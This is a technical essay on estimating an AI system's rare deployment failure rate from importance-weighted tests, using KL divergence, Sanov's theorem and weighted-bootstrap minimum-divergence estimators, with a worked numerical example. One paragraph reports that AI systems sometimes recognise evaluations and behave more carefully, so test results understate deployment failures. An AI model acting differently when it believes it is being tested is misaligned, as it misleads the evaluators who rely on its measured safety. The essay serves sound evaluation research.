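# Estimating an AI system's rare-failure rate from reweighted tests by minimum KL divergence

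## Estimating deployment failures from tests drawn from another distribution

The failure rate of an AI system is the probability that the system does some specified bad thing, such as deleting a user's files or explaining how to make a nerve agent, on an input from ordinary use. Developers want to know it before release, when there is no ordinary use to count. They have to rely on tests instead, and they mostly chose the test inputs because those inputs tend to provoke failure. The standard correction is importance weighting, in which the evaluator counts each test result more or less heavily according to how common its input is in real use compared with the test set. Some evaluators then fit a statistical model to the weighted results by choosing, from a family of models, the one that minimises the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from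 another. Large-deviation theory, the part of probability theory that deals with how quickly very untypical samples become improbable, connects that choice to the older method of maximum likelihood. It is less clear how much to trust the final estimate when the evaluator has to estimate the weights too.

### Why evaluators skew their tests

If an evaluator estimates a failure rate by counting failures on n inputs drawn from ordinary use, the estimate has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the true probability of failure. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) apply this to an AI system that fails once in 100,000 times. Reducing the standard error to one in a million takes about 10 million runs, which is very expensive for systems that write out long reasoning before they answer. Yet rates this small matter when a system handles many queries. Over a million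 queries, a system with 99.9% reliability fails 1,000 times on average, compared with 10 times at 99.999%. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) are also concerned with rare but severe failures in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*.

Fortunately for evaluators, failures cluster. Kim and colleagues took templates of school mathematics problems, varied the names and numbers to get roughly 100,000 versions of each, and ran three small AI systems on them. On one template, about 82% of the failures of gpt-oss-20b (run at low reasoning effort) came on problems containing the fraction 2/7. An evaluator who finds such a cluster can put most of the tests there. In the best case this cut the number of runs needed for a given precision by a factor of 156; in a less favourable one the factor was 3.7. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, which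 skews the sampling of harmful answers, points the same way. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports that on most queries in StrongREJECT, a benchmark of harmful requests, 1,000 draws from a skewed distribution gave about the same estimate as 10,000 plain draws. (Ten thousand plain draws cannot pin down a rate much below 1 in 10,000, so that comparison does not reach the really rare harms.)

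The drawback is that the raw test rate no longer describes deployment. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) gives a raw test rate and a simulated deployment rate for the same AI system. On a set of conversations chosen to be hard, GPT-5.6 Sol produced disallowed sexual content 5.2% of the time. In a simulation built from ordinary ChatGPT conversations, OpenAI put the rate for sexual content at 0.07%, about 70 times lower. The raw rate may also be wrong about the direction of change. From GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the rate on hard conversations fell from 5.6% to 5.2%, which could easily be noise, while the simulated rate rose from 0.05% to 0.07%. OpenAI warns that error rates on the hard set are "not representative of average production traffic", and repeats the warning in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

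### Weighting the results back

The deployment distribution P is the distribution of inputs the AI system receives in real use, and the test distribution Q is the one from which the evaluator drew the n test inputs. The importance weight w of an input is the ratio P/Q at that input. For example, an input that is twice as common in the tests as in deployment has a weight of one half.

Let x stand for one observation, meaning an input together with what the AI system did with it. F is the failure event, the set of observations that count as failures, and μ = P(F) is the failure rate in deployment. The indicator 1_F(x) equals 1 when x is a failure and 0 otherwise. The plain weighted estimator is

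μ̂ = (1/n) Σ w_i 1_F(x_i)

It is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated test runs equals μ. The proof takes two lines:

E_Q( w(x) 1_F(x) ) = Σ_x Q(x) · (P(x)/Q(x)) · 1_F(x)

= Σ_(x in F) P(x) = P(F) = μ

The first line uses P(x)/Q(x) for the whole observation, while w is a ratio for the input alone. The two agree if the AI system behaves the same way on a given input in both settings, because the probability of its behaviour then cancels. The first line also divides by Q(x), so Q must give some probability to every failure that can happen in deployment. Kim and colleagues state this condition for the estimator. If the tests could never have produced some kind of failure, the estimate is too low on average, and reweighting can't fix it because there are no test results of that kind to weight. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) sets a stricter condition, that every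 input that can occur in deployment must be able to occur in the tests. That condition is appropriate there because the paper covers averages of any quantity, whereas counting failures only requires that the tests can produce every failure possible in deployment.

A common variant divides by the sum of the weights instead of by n:

μ̂_SN = Σ w_i 1_F(x_i) / Σ w_i

This is the self-normalised estimator. It works even when the evaluator knows the weights only up to a constant factor, and the probabilities it assigns always sum to 1. But it is biased, though the bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n, and it needs Q to cover everything in P. Hesterberg (1995), in *Weighted Average Importance Sampling and Defensive Mixture Distributions*, recommended the plain version for small probabilities. A test without a failure adds zero to the plain sum whatever its weight, but in the self-normalised version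 its weight still adds noise to the denominator.

The plain and self-normalised estimators can differ greatly in error. In one of Hesterberg's simulations, the task was to estimate the probability of the top 1% tail of a normal distribution from 40 draws centred on the edge of the tail. The mean squared error, in squared percentage points, was 0.068 for the plain estimator and 4.14 for the self-normalised one. Ordinary unweighted sampling would have given 2.475, so self-normalising did worse than not using importance sampling. The design was harsh for the self-normalised estimator because few draws came from the bulk of the distribution, and designs with more draws there narrowed the gap considerably.

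### KL divergence and maximum likelihood

Both estimators above just count. The fitted-model approach needs a notion of closeness between distributions, and the usual one is the KL divergence. For two distributions A and B over a finite set of possible observations,

D(A‖B) = Σ_x A(x) log( A(x)/B(x) )

With natural logarithms, the divergence is measured in nats. It is zero when A and B are identical and positive otherwise. Swapping A and B can change the value, so the divergence is not a distance in the everyday sense. For example, if an outcome has positive probability under A but zero probability under B, D(A‖B) is infinite, while D(B‖A) may be small.

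Maximum likelihood is the standard way to fit a statistical model. The evaluator has a family of fitted models P_θ, one for each value of a parameter θ, and picks the θ under which the observed data were most probable, which means maximising Σ log p_θ(x_i). To connect this with KL divergence, let P_n be the empirical measure, the distribution that puts mass 1/n on each of the n observations. Then

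D(P_n‖P_θ) = Σ_x P_n(x) log P_n(x) − (1/n) Σ log p_θ(x_i)

The first term does not depend on θ, so minimizing D(P_n‖P_θ) over θ is the same as maximizing the log-likelihood.

Csiszár and Shields (2004), in *Information Theory and Statistics*, prove a sharper version for finite sets. The probability that P_θ gives to a particular sample equals the probability that P_n gives to it, multiplied by exp(−n D(P_n‖P_θ)). (Their formula has 2 in place of e because they use base-2 logarithms.) Each extra nat of divergence therefore lowers the sample's probability under the fitted model by a factor of e for every observation. The same exponential is the basis of Sanov's theorem, the large-deviation result on the chance that a whole sample looks like a draw from some other distribution.

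### The weighted fit and what it assumes

The procedure under examination puts the weights inside the likelihood. The evaluator chooses θ to maximise

Σ w_i log p_θ(x_i)

and reads the failure rate off the result as P_θ(F). In KL terms, this finds the P_θ closest to the weighted empirical measure, which puts w_i/n on each observation (rescaled, if necessary, so that the masses add up to 1). The motive is the same cancellation as before. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift* (2023) points out that the weighted loss is an unbiased estimate of the loss in deployment. With exact weights and plenty of data, then, the fit heads for the smallest D(P‖P_θ), where an unweighted fit would head for the smallest D(Q‖P_θ).

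The estimated failure rate depends on the weights, the fitted model and an assumption about behaviour. Any one of these can be wrong on its own.

The weights are exact only if the evaluator knows both P and Q. Kim and colleagues know both because they define deployment as a uniform draw from a template they wrote. For a real product, the evaluator usually knows Q and has to estimate P, or the ratio P/Q directly, from the available deployment data. The unbiasedness proof above does not cover the estimated weight ŵ.

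The choice of fitted model matters because its family may not contain the truth. *When is Importance Weighting Correction Needed for Covariate Shift Adaptation?* (2023) recounts Shimodaira's 2000 result for regression, where the fitted model predicts an outcome from an input. If the family contains the true relationship, ordinary maximum likelihood finds it without weights. If it does not, as when someone fits a straight line to a curve, the unweighted fit gives the line that best suits the test inputs, which can be badly wrong for the deployment inputs. Weighting moves the fit towards the family's best member for deployment, but even that member may fit poorly.

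In the simplest family, every input has the same failure probability θ. Maximising the weighted log-likelihood then gives θ = Σ w_i 1_F(x_i) / Σ w_i, which is the self-normalised estimator again, so the fit adds nothing to a weighted count. A fitted model adds information when its family links different inputs, so that results on one kind of input inform the estimate for another. The accuracy of the estimate then depends on whether those inputs are actually related in the way the family assumes.

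The assumption that behaviour on a given input stays the same when the distribution of inputs changes between test and deployment is called covariate shift. Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) make this assumption in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, in their method for turning benchmark scores into deployment scores. They let the mix of item types, such as difficulty levels, differ between the benchmark and deployment, but assume that behaviour within each type is the same. (They use Q for the deployment distribution, the reverse of the notation here.) They derive theory for this deployment-weighted score, but their experiments on eight benchmarks use a different estimator, so the paper does not test how well the assumption holds.

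Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, note that AI systems sometimes infer that they are being evaluated and behave differently as a result. If a system is more careful when it recognises a test, even perfect weights yield its failure rate when it believes it is being tested, which may be lower than its rate in deployment.

### A running example

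Suppose an AI system receives three kinds of input in deployment: ordinary chat, tasks in which it uses software tools, and hazardous requests. The evaluator runs 10,000 tests that heavily overrepresent the last two kinds.

| Kind of input | Share of deployment (P) | Tests | Share of tests (Q) | Weight w = P/Q | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 98.99% | 4,000 | 40% | 2.475 | 0 |
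| Tool-using tasks | 1% | 4,000 | 40% | 0.025 | 4 |
| Hazardous requests | 0.01% | 2,000 | 20% | 0.0005 | 200 |

The weight for each type of request is its share of deployment divided by its share of the tests, which is 0.9899/0.4 for chat, 0.01/0.4 for tool use and 0.0001/0.2 for hazardous requests. The deployment and test mixes are far apart, with D(P‖Q) at about 0.86 nats and D(Q‖P) at about 2.63.

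The raw failure rate is 204 out of 10,000, or 2.04%. The plain weighted estimate is

(4 × 0.025 + 200 × 0.0005) / 10,000 = 0.2 / 10,000

which is 2 in 100,000, about a thousandth of the raw rate. The four tool-use failures contribute exactly as much to it as the 200 hazardous ones. The weights of all 10,000 tests happen to add up to 10,000, so the self-normalised estimator gives the same answer.

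To get the standard error, the evaluator divides the variance of the 10,000 values w_i 1_F(x_i) by 10,000 and takes the square root. The squared values add up to 4 × 0.025² + 200 × 0.0005² = 0.00255. Dividing by 10,000 gives a mean square of 2.55 × 10⁻⁷, and subtracting the square of the mean to get the variance hardly changes it. The standard error is about 5 × 10⁻⁶, or 0.5 in 100,000. Plain sampling from deployment would take nearly 800,000 runs to reach the same standard error. With only 10,000 plain draws, the evaluator would probably have seen no failures.

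This standard error of 0.5 leaves out uncertainty about the weights, which it treats as exact, and about the failure rate in chat. Almost all of it comes from the four tool-use failures. The 4,000 chat tests represent almost 99% of real use but add nothing to it, because none of them failed. If one had failed, the estimate would have risen from 2 to nearly 27 in 100,000.

The example also shows Shimodaira's point. Fitting a single failure probability for all inputs gives 2.04% without weights and 2 in 100,000 with them. If each kind of input has its own probability, the estimates are 0, 0.1% and 10% with or without weights, because all tests of one kind share the same weight and it cancels. The evaluator still needs each kind's share of deployment inputs under P to combine the three probabilities into one rate.

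Nobody disputes this arithmetic, but there are at least four views on what would justify relying on the figure of 2 in 100,000. One is that large-deviation theory justifies the minimum-KL fit. This view draws on *Weighted sampling, Maximum Likelihood and minimum divergence estimators* (2012), which shows that maximum likelihood under weighted sampling minimises a divergence set by the distribution of the weights. Statisticians in Hesterberg's tradition would trust the weighted count when the evaluator designed Q and knows P, and would see little need for a fitted model. Others accept that P is unknown in practice and would use weights estimated from deployment data, provided the evaluator carries the error in those weights through to the final rate. Williams and colleagues would rather estimate the rate without reweighting, by running the new AI system on a representative sample of real past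 conversations.

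## The large-deviation argument for the minimum-KL fit

Different measures of how far a fitted model is from the data can give very different failure rates when the family of models is wrong. In the running example, 204 of the 6,000 tests on tool-using tasks and hazardous requests failed, with observed failure rates of 0.1% and 10% respectively. Suppose an evaluator fits these results, without weights, using a family in which both kinds of input have the same failure probability θ and keep their observed shares of the tests. This family is badly wrong, since the observed rates are so different. Minimising D(P_n‖P_θ) gives θ = 3.4%. Swapping the arguments and minimising D(P_θ‖P_n) gives 0.48%, and minimising the chi-square divergence, ½ Σ (P_n − P_θ)²/P_θ, gives 5.6%.

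An evaluator who fits by minimum KL divergence needs a reason for choosing that divergence and the order of its arguments. Defenders of the procedure take their reason from large-deviation theory. They argue that each sampling scheme has its own rate at which unrepresentative samples become improbable, that this rate is a divergence, and that the evaluator should fit with the divergence for the scheme that produced the data. For independent draws, that divergence is D(P_n‖P_θ).

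### Sanov's theorem

Take n independent draws from a distribution B over K possible outcomes. Their empirical measure P_n will usually be close to B. Sanov's theorem gives the chance that it lands instead in some set Π of distributions that excludes B. As n grows,

−(1/n) log Prob(P_n in Π) → the smallest D(A‖B) for any A in Π

Roughly speaking, the probability falls as exp(−n D(A‖B)), where A is the member of Π closest to B.

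Csiszár and Shields prove this by counting. The number of empirical measures that n draws can produce is the binomial coefficient (n+K−1 choose K−1), which grows only as a power of n. Any one of them, say A, has probability at most exp(−n D(A‖B)), and at least that bound divided by the number of possible measures. The probability that the empirical measure falls in Π is a sum of these probabilities, and there are few enough of them that the largest determines the exponent.

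The proof assumes that B gives every outcome positive probability and that Π has no parts without an interior. The second assumption is needed because the frequencies in a sample of n are multiples of 1/n and might never fall in a very thin set. *A simple proof of Sanov's theorem* (Csiszár, 2006) gives a short proof that also covers infinite sets of outcomes.

In the running example there are three kinds of input, so 10,000 draws can produce about 50 million different mixes. D(Q‖P) is 2.63 nats, so the chance that 10,000 deployment inputs would have the same mix as the tests is about exp(−26,300). Allowing for the 50 million possible mixes changes that exponent by at most 18. The chance that 10,000 draws from the test distribution would have the deployment mix is about exp(−8,600). The first chance is far smaller because it requires 2,000 hazardous requests, where 10,000 deployment inputs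 would normally include one.

### Maximum likelihood from counts

Counting also explains why it makes sense to minimise D(P_n‖P_θ), which is what maximum likelihood does. Michel Broniatowski and Zhansheng Cao, in *Weighted sampling, Maximum Likelihood and minimum divergence estimators*, begin with a thought experiment. For each θ, imagine drawing n new observations from P_θ. How likely are they to reproduce the sample that the evaluator actually saw, ignoring the order? If outcome j occurred n_j times, the multinomial formula gives

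Prob_θ(same counts) = n!/(n_1! ⋯ n_K!) × P_θ(1)^(n_1) ⋯ P_θ(K)^(n_K)

(Their paper prints the factorials upside down. This does no harm, since the factorials do not involve θ.)

Now take logarithms and divide by n. Stirling's approximation, log n! ≈ n log n − n, turns the factorials into −Σ P_n(j) log P_n(j), where P_n(j) = n_j/n. The remaining factors become Σ P_n(j) log P_θ(j). Adding the two,

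(1/n) log Prob_θ(same counts) ≈ −Σ P_n(j) log( P_n(j)/P_θ(j) ) = −D(P_n‖P_θ)

The probability of reproducing the sample's counts is therefore about exp(−n D(P_n‖P_θ)). Only the factorials were approximated, and they don't depend on θ, so minimizing the divergence over θ is exactly the same as maximizing the likelihood at every sample size.

For example, 4 of the 4,000 tool-using tests failed. If the true failure rate were 0.1%, a new run of 4,000 tests would produce exactly four failures about 20% of the time. That probability would be 5.7% if the rate were 0.2%, and about 9% if it were 0.05%. Moving θ from 0.1% to 0.2% raises D(P_n‖P_θ) from zero to 0.000307 nats, and exp(−4,000 × 0.000307) is 0.29, which matches the ratio of 5.7% to 20%.

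With continuous outcomes, a new sample would never reproduce the old one exactly, so Broniatowski and Cao divide the outcomes into k cells and require only approximate agreement in every cell. The log-probability per observation then differs from the KL value by at most k log(n+1)/n, which goes to zero as n grows if k is fixed.

The large-deviation argument is a good reason to prefer D(P_n‖P_θ) when the observations are independent draws and the family is roughly right, but a weaker one when the family is wrong. For example, the 3.4% fitted to the 6,000 tests is the value most likely to reproduce the data among models with a single failure probability, but it doesn't match the failure rate on either tool-using tasks or hazardous requests.

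### I-projections and the shape of rare samples

The exponent in Sanov's theorem depends on only one member of Π. Csiszár (1975), in *I-Divergence Geometry of Probability Distributions and Minimization Problems*, called this member the I-projection of B onto Π. It is the distribution A* in Π for which

D(A*‖B) = min D(A‖B) over all A in Π

Csiszár assumes that Π is convex, meaning that every mixture of two members is also a member. B then has at most one I-projection onto Π, because D(A‖B) is strictly convex in A. An I-projection exists if Π is also closed and contains a distribution with finite divergence from B.

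Suppose an AI system receives 1,000 inputs in one day, and at least 5% of them are not ordinary chat. The expected share of non-chat inputs is 1.01%. Let Π be the set of mixes with at least 5% non-chat inputs. The I-projection of the deployment distribution P onto Π is as follows.

| Kind of input | Deployment (P) | I-projection of P onto Π |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 98.99% | 95% |
| Tool-using tasks | 1% | 4.95% |
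| Hazardous requests | 0.01% | 0.0495% |

Its divergence from P is 0.0409 nats. If inputs arrive independently, the chance of such a day is at most exp(−40.9), about 2 in a billion billion.

The table also illustrates the form that I-projections take. Suppose that Π contains the distributions under which some features f_1, …, f_k have specified averages. These are linear constraints, because the average of a feature is a linear function of the probabilities. Csiszár showed that the I-projection then has an exponential form,

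A*(x) = c B(x) exp( t_1 f_1(x) + ⋯ + t_k f_k(x) )

where c makes the probabilities add up to 1. (The exception is outcomes to which the constraints force zero probability.) In words, the I-projection changes the relative probability of two outcomes only if they differ in some constrained feature. In the example the only such feature is whether an input is something other than chat. Tool-using tasks and hazardous requests therefore both become 4.95 times as common, and stay in the ratio of 100 to 1.

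Csiszár also proved an inequality that resembles Pythagoras' theorem, with KL divergence in place of squared distance. For every A in Π,

D(A‖B) ≥ D(A‖A*) + D(A*‖B)

Every other member of Π therefore diverges from B by more than the I-projection does, and the difference is at least that member's divergence from the I-projection. With a finite number of linear constraints, the two sides of the inequality are equal. A mix of 95% chat, 4% tool-using tasks and 1% hazardous requests just meets the 5% threshold, and its divergence from P is 0.0624 nats, or 0.0215 + 0.0409. The test mix Q is 60% non-chat, well past the threshold, and its inequality is strict, with 2.63 on the left and 1.73 on the right. Csiszár warned against relying too much on geometric intuition, and gave an example with infinitely many linear constraints in which the equality fails.

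By Sanov's theorem and the Pythagorean inequality, a sample resembling some other member A of Π is at most about exp(−n D(A‖A*)) times as probable as one resembling A*. Nearly all samples that land in Π therefore land close to A*. The conditional limit theorem states that, given that P_n lies in Π, P_n converges to A* in probability, and any fixed number of the draws behave in the limit like independent draws from A*. Csiszár proved a general form in *Sanov property, generalized I-projection and a conditional limit theorem* (1984), and Csiszár, Cover and Choi give a version for finite sets in *Conditional Limit Theorems under Markov Conditioning* (1987).

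On the unusual day in the example, we should therefore expect about 50 non-chat inputs, nearly all of them tool-using tasks. A hazardous request would appear on about half of such days. Csiszár and colleagues note that Van Campenhout and Cover had already proved the theorem for linear constraints, and had used it to justify the rule that someone who learns that some averages have changed should adopt the distribution closest to the old one in KL divergence.

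A defender of the minimum-KL fit can fairly say that KL divergence is more than a convention here, because it determines what the sample will look like. But the theorem applies to chance variation in samples from a known B. If an AI company saw five times the usual share of non-chat inputs, it would suspect a new customer or an attack and have no reason to expect the 100 to 1 ratio to hold.

### Projecting in the other direction

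An I-projection minimises the KL divergence D(A‖B) over its first argument, A, with B fixed. Maximum likelihood minimises D(P_n‖P_θ) over its second argument, P_θ, with P_n fixed, so Csiszár and Shields call the maximum-likelihood estimate a "reverse I-projection".

For failure rates, the order matters most when one of the two distributions gives an outcome zero probability, because the divergence can then be infinite. Maximum likelihood therefore never chooses a model that gives zero probability to an observed failure, while minimising D(P_θ‖P_n) gives zero probability to any outcome that did not happen in the tests. None of the 4,000 chat tests failed, so an evaluator who minimised D(P_θ‖P_n) would have to set the chat failure rate to exactly zero, whatever family they used. This is a strong reason to keep the data first, as in D(P_n‖P_θ).

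Grendar (2006), in *Conditioning by Rare Sources*, found a Bayesian counterpart to these results. A Bayesian starts with a prior over the possible sources of the data. If a closed, convex set of sources excludes the true source A, the set's posterior probability decays exponentially as data accumulate. Conditional on the source being in that set, the posterior concentrates on the member B with the smallest D(A‖B). This again minimises over the second argument, as maximum likelihood does.

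The two kinds of projection meet in exponential families, which consist of all the distributions

P_θ(x) = c(θ) B(x) exp( θ_1 f_1(x) + ⋯ + θ_k f_k(x) )

for a fixed base distribution B and fixed features. Csiszár and Shields prove that the maximum-likelihood estimate in such a family is the I-projection of B onto the set of distributions whose feature averages match the sample's. The proof uses the Pythagorean equality. The empirical measure P_n belongs to that set, so for every θ

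D(P_n‖P_θ) = D(P_n‖A*) + D(A*‖P_θ)

D(P_n‖A*) does not depend on θ, and D(A*‖P_θ) is smallest, at zero, when P_θ = A*. Maximum likelihood therefore makes the smallest change to B, in KL terms, that reproduces the observed averages. (If the sample has no failures at all, the family has no exact maximum. The parameter for the failure feature runs off to minus infinity, and the estimate of zero exists only as a limit.)

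### Random weights and their divergences

Broniatowski and Cao extended the argument from samples in which every observation counts once to weighted samples like those used in the bootstrap, a method for judging the variability of an estimate by repeatedly perturbing the data. In the weighted bootstrap, the statistician keeps the observations x_1, …, x_n fixed and draws independent random weights W_1, …, W_n from a single distribution with mean 1 and variance 1. The weighted empirical measure puts mass W_i/n on each x_i, so its total mass is only approximately 1, and some points can have negative mass if the distribution allows negative weights.

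The thought experiment is the same as before, except that each imagined sample from P_θ now gets fresh random weights. How likely is its weighted empirical measure to be close to the one based on the real data? Suppose the real data come from a member of the family with parameter θ_T, and P_θ allows everything that can happen under P_(θ_T). Broniatowski and Cao prove that the probability decays exponentially in n. As the required closeness becomes stricter, the exponent tends to

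φ^W(P_(θ_T), P_θ) = Σ_x P_θ(x) M*( P_(θ_T)(x)/P_θ(x) )

where M* depends only on the distribution of the weights:

M*(x) = sup_t [ tx − log E exp(tW) ]

Here sup_t means the largest value over all t. By Cramér's theorem, the average of m independent copies of W is close to x with probability about exp(−m M*(x)).

Broniatowski (2021), in *Minimum Divergence Estimators, Maximum Likelihood and the Generalized Bootstrap*, sketches why the formula holds on a finite set. A sample of n from P_θ contains outcome j about n P_θ(j) times. For the weighted sample to look like some distribution A, the weights on each outcome j must average A(j)/P_θ(j). By Cramér's theorem, this has probability about exp(−n P_θ(j) M*(A(j)/P_θ(j))). The weights on different outcomes are independent, so these probabilities multiply to give about exp(−n φ^W(A, P_θ)).

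The θ most likely to reproduce the weighted sample is therefore the one that minimises φ^W, or in practice an estimate of it, since θ_T is unknown. The distribution of the weights determines which divergence φ^W is, and three cases have short derivations.

With Poisson weights of mean 1, log E exp(tW) = e^t − 1. The expression tx − e^t + 1 is largest at t = log x, so M*(x) = x log x − x + 1. When we substitute this into the formula for φ^W, the last two terms cancel because both distributions sum to 1. This leaves D(A‖P_θ), the KL divergence with the data in the first position, as in ordinary maximum likelihood. The match makes sense because Poisson weights approximate ordinary resampling. When n is large, the number of times a given observation appears in n draws with replacement from the data is approximately Poisson with mean 1.

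With exponential weights, log E exp(tW) = −log(1 − t) for t below 1. The maximum of tx + log(1 − t) is at t = 1 − 1/x, so M*(x) = x − 1 − log x and the divergence is D(P_θ‖A), with the arguments swapped. Broniatowski and Cao call this the likelihood divergence, which can be confusing because it matches the maximum-likelihood criterion only if the data and the fitted model also swap places. When exponential weights are rescaled to add up to 1, the weighted empirical measure is also a random draw from a Bayesian posterior for the unknown distribution.

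If the weights are normal with mean 1 and variance 1, then log E exp(tW) = t + t²/2. The maximum of xt − log E exp(tW) over t is at t = x − 1, so M*(x) = (x − 1)²/2, which gives the chi-square divergence. About 16% of such weights are negative.

Broniatowski's later paper gives weight distributions for most of the divergences in common use. The table adds two of them to the three above.

| Distribution of W | M*(x) | Divergence when the weighted sample looks like A |
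|---|---|---|
| Poisson | x log x − x + 1 | D(A‖P_θ) |
| Exponential | x − 1 − log x | D(P_θ‖A) |
| Normal | (x − 1)²/2 | Chi-square: ½ Σ (A − P_θ)²/P_θ |
| Inverse Gaussian | (x − 1)²/(2x) | Chi-square with A in the denominator: ½ Σ (A − P_θ)²/A |
| Sum of a Poisson number (mean 2) of exponential variables with mean ½ | 2(√x − 1)² | Hellinger: 2 Σ (√A − √P_θ)² |

For the 6,000 tests, the 3.4% estimate corresponds to Poisson weights, 0.48% to exponential weights, and 5.6% to normal weights. The matching weights can also be found from a chosen divergence. Broniatowski (2015) does this in *A weighted bootstrap procedure for divergence minimization problems*, then estimates the exponent by simulation instead of solving a minimisation problem over distributions.

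The 2021 paper covers only finite sets, but it handles weights that do not add up to n. Broniatowski divides each weight by the sum of the weights, so that the weighted measure is a probability distribution. This changes the exponent, which for Poisson weights becomes 1 − exp(−D(A‖P_θ)). The new exponent increases with D(A‖P_θ), so the best θ is the same. The paper proves that the best θ is also unchanged for the other divergences in this family.

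The weighted argument holds only in the limit of large n, unlike the multinomial one. The 2021 paper also uses the unweighted P_n in the divergence for its main estimator, on the grounds that P_n is the best available approximation to the true distribution and random weights only add noise. It presents the version with the weighted measure as a bootstrap estimate.

### Exponential families and optimal tests

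Broniatowski and Cao calculate their divergences with a dual formula, which replaces the divergence by a maximum over members of the fitted family and so also works for continuous data. In an exponential family this leads to a simple equation for θ. Write C(θ) for −log c(θ), the logarithm of the normalising constant. Its gradient ∇C(θ) is the vector of feature averages under P_θ. The estimate solves

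∇C(θ) = (1/n) Σ W_i f(x_i)

so the fitted model reproduces the weighted averages of the features. The 2021 version divides by Σ W_i instead of n, which makes no difference when the weights average exactly 1.

For a given set of weights, this equation is the same whichever divergence we start from. The single-θ family fitted to the 6,000 tests is an exponential family, and the dual formula gives 3.4% for all three divergences. Minimising the other two divergences directly gives 0.48% and 5.6%. Broniatowski states that the direct and dual methods agree on finite sets, but agreement is guaranteed only when the family can match the observed frequencies, and no single θ can match both 0.1% and 10%. The dual method helps the case for weighted likelihood, because it leads back to the likelihood equation even when the weights correspond to a different divergence.

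Broniatowski and Cao also prove that a hypothesis test based on the estimated divergence φ^W is Bahadur efficient among tests that use a continuous function of the same weighted empirical measure. This means that if the true parameter is θ′ and we test for θ, no other test in this class makes the p-value shrink at a faster exponential rate as data accumulate.

For any such test, the exponent of the p-value is the smallest φ^W(A, P_θ) among distributions A whose test statistic is at least as extreme as that of P_θ′. P_θ′ is always one of these distributions, so the exponent cannot exceed φ^W(P_θ′, P_θ). If the test statistic is the divergence itself, every distribution at least as extreme as P_θ′ has a divergence of at least φ^W(P_θ′, P_θ), so the exponent equals this bound.

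For rare failures, even the best exponent is small. If the failure rate on tool-using tasks is 0.2% and the evaluator tests the hypothesis that it is 0.1%, the KL exponent is 0.00039 nats per test, so the p-value falls by a factor of e about every 2,600 tests. Bahadur efficiency also concerns the choice between two hypotheses in the limit of large samples, so it gives no margin of error for a failure rate estimated from four failures.

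In *Large Deviations and Bahadur Efficiency for General Divergence-based Estimators*, Collamore and Vidyashankar study the chance that a minimum-divergence estimate overshoots the truth by a given amount when the data are independent draws. Whichever divergence the statistician minimises, the exponent of this probability is the smallest KL divergence over a set of distributions, and only the set depends on the choice. Under further assumptions, the paper establishes Bahadur efficiency for general divergences. KL therefore looks like the natural scale for improbability under independent sampling, but a statistician could minimise another divergence and still have an efficient test.

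### From random weights to weighted test results

An evaluator with importance-weighted test results maximises Σ w_i log p_θ(x_i). In an exponential family, setting the gradient to zero gives

∇C(θ) = Σ w_i f(x_i) / Σ w_i

This is Broniatowski's equation with the importance weights w_i in place of the random weights W_i. A defender infers that the weighted fit is itself a maximum-likelihood estimate, adapted to weighted sampling as the ordinary estimate is adapted to independent draws. On this view, the fitted P_θ is the member of the family most likely to reproduce the reweighted tests, and its failure rate P_θ(F) has the same standing as any other maximum-likelihood estimate.

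If the failure indicator is one of the features, the equation also makes P_θ(F) equal the self-normalised weighted count, which is 2 in 100,000 in the running example. Other features can then help describe which inputs fail without changing the overall rate.

The defender can also claim error bars. Broniatowski and Cao show that, with the observations held fixed, estimators under random weighting have the same asymptotic variance as the ordinary estimators under independent sampling, so the usual confidence regions and likelihood-ratio tests still apply unchanged.

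The argument is most attractive when the evaluator has to estimate the weights. The estimated weights ŵ are noisy and, after rescaling, average 1. The theorem allows weights that vary randomly around 1, so a defender of the argument can treat the noise in ŵ as part of the sampling scheme and trust the fit despite it. This reasoning requires importance weights to behave like the theorem's W_i, which the statistician draws independently of the observations.

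## Importance sampling with weights known by design

An evaluator who chose the test distribution Q and knows P can calculate every weight w = P/Q exactly, and so does not need the argument from random weights. The plain weighted estimator is then unbiased at any sample size, as long as Q covers the failures, and the proof requires no fitted model or limit theorem. The only remaining error is ordinary sampling error, which more tests will reduce. People who take this view still use KL divergence, but only to choose the tests. A bad KL fit at that stage makes the estimate noisier but does not bias it.

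### The ideal test distribution

Suppose that the evaluator could draw observations from any distribution at all. The best choice would be P restricted to failures:

Q*(x) = P(x) 1_F(x) / μ

Q* is the conditional distribution P(·|F). Every draw from it is a failure with weight P(x)/Q*(x) = μ, so a single test would give the exact failure rate. A proposal is a distribution that the evaluator picks so that failures occur more often, and statisticians call Q* the zero-variance proposal. But the formula for Q* contains μ, the failure rate the evaluator wants to find. Q* also works only with the plain estimator. Because every draw is a failure, the self-normalised estimator would divide the total weight of the failures by itself and give a failure rate of 100%.

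In the running example, if we take the observed failure rates as true, half of all failures in deployment come from tool-using tasks and half from hazardous requests. Q* would therefore be an even mix of failed tool-using tasks and failed hazardous requests. But the evaluator can't sample from Q*, because the evaluator controls only the inputs and 99.9% of tool-using tasks succeed. The best mix of inputs gives each kind a share proportional to its probability under P times the square root of its failure probability, or 91% tool-using tasks and 9% hazardous requests. With 10,000 tests, this mix would reduce the standard error from 0.5 to 0.35 per 100,000. To do much better, the evaluator has to make failures more frequent on a given input.

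The best mix also contains no ordinary chat. That is fine if chat never fails, and otherwise the estimate leaves out every chat failure.

### The cross-entropy method

The cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein developed in the late 1990s, looks for a usable approximation to Q*. The evaluator picks a family of proposals Q_φ that are easy to sample from, and tries to minimise D(Q*‖Q_φ). Writing out the divergence gives

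D(Q*‖Q_φ) = Σ Q*(x) log Q*(x) − (1/μ) Σ P(x) 1_F(x) log Q_φ(x)

The first term does not depend on φ, and μ only rescales the second, so the evaluator can ignore both. The remaining sum is an average over P, which the evaluator can estimate from tests drawn from any earlier proposal. The new proposal is the one that maximises

Σ w_i 1_F(x_i) log Q_φ(x_i)

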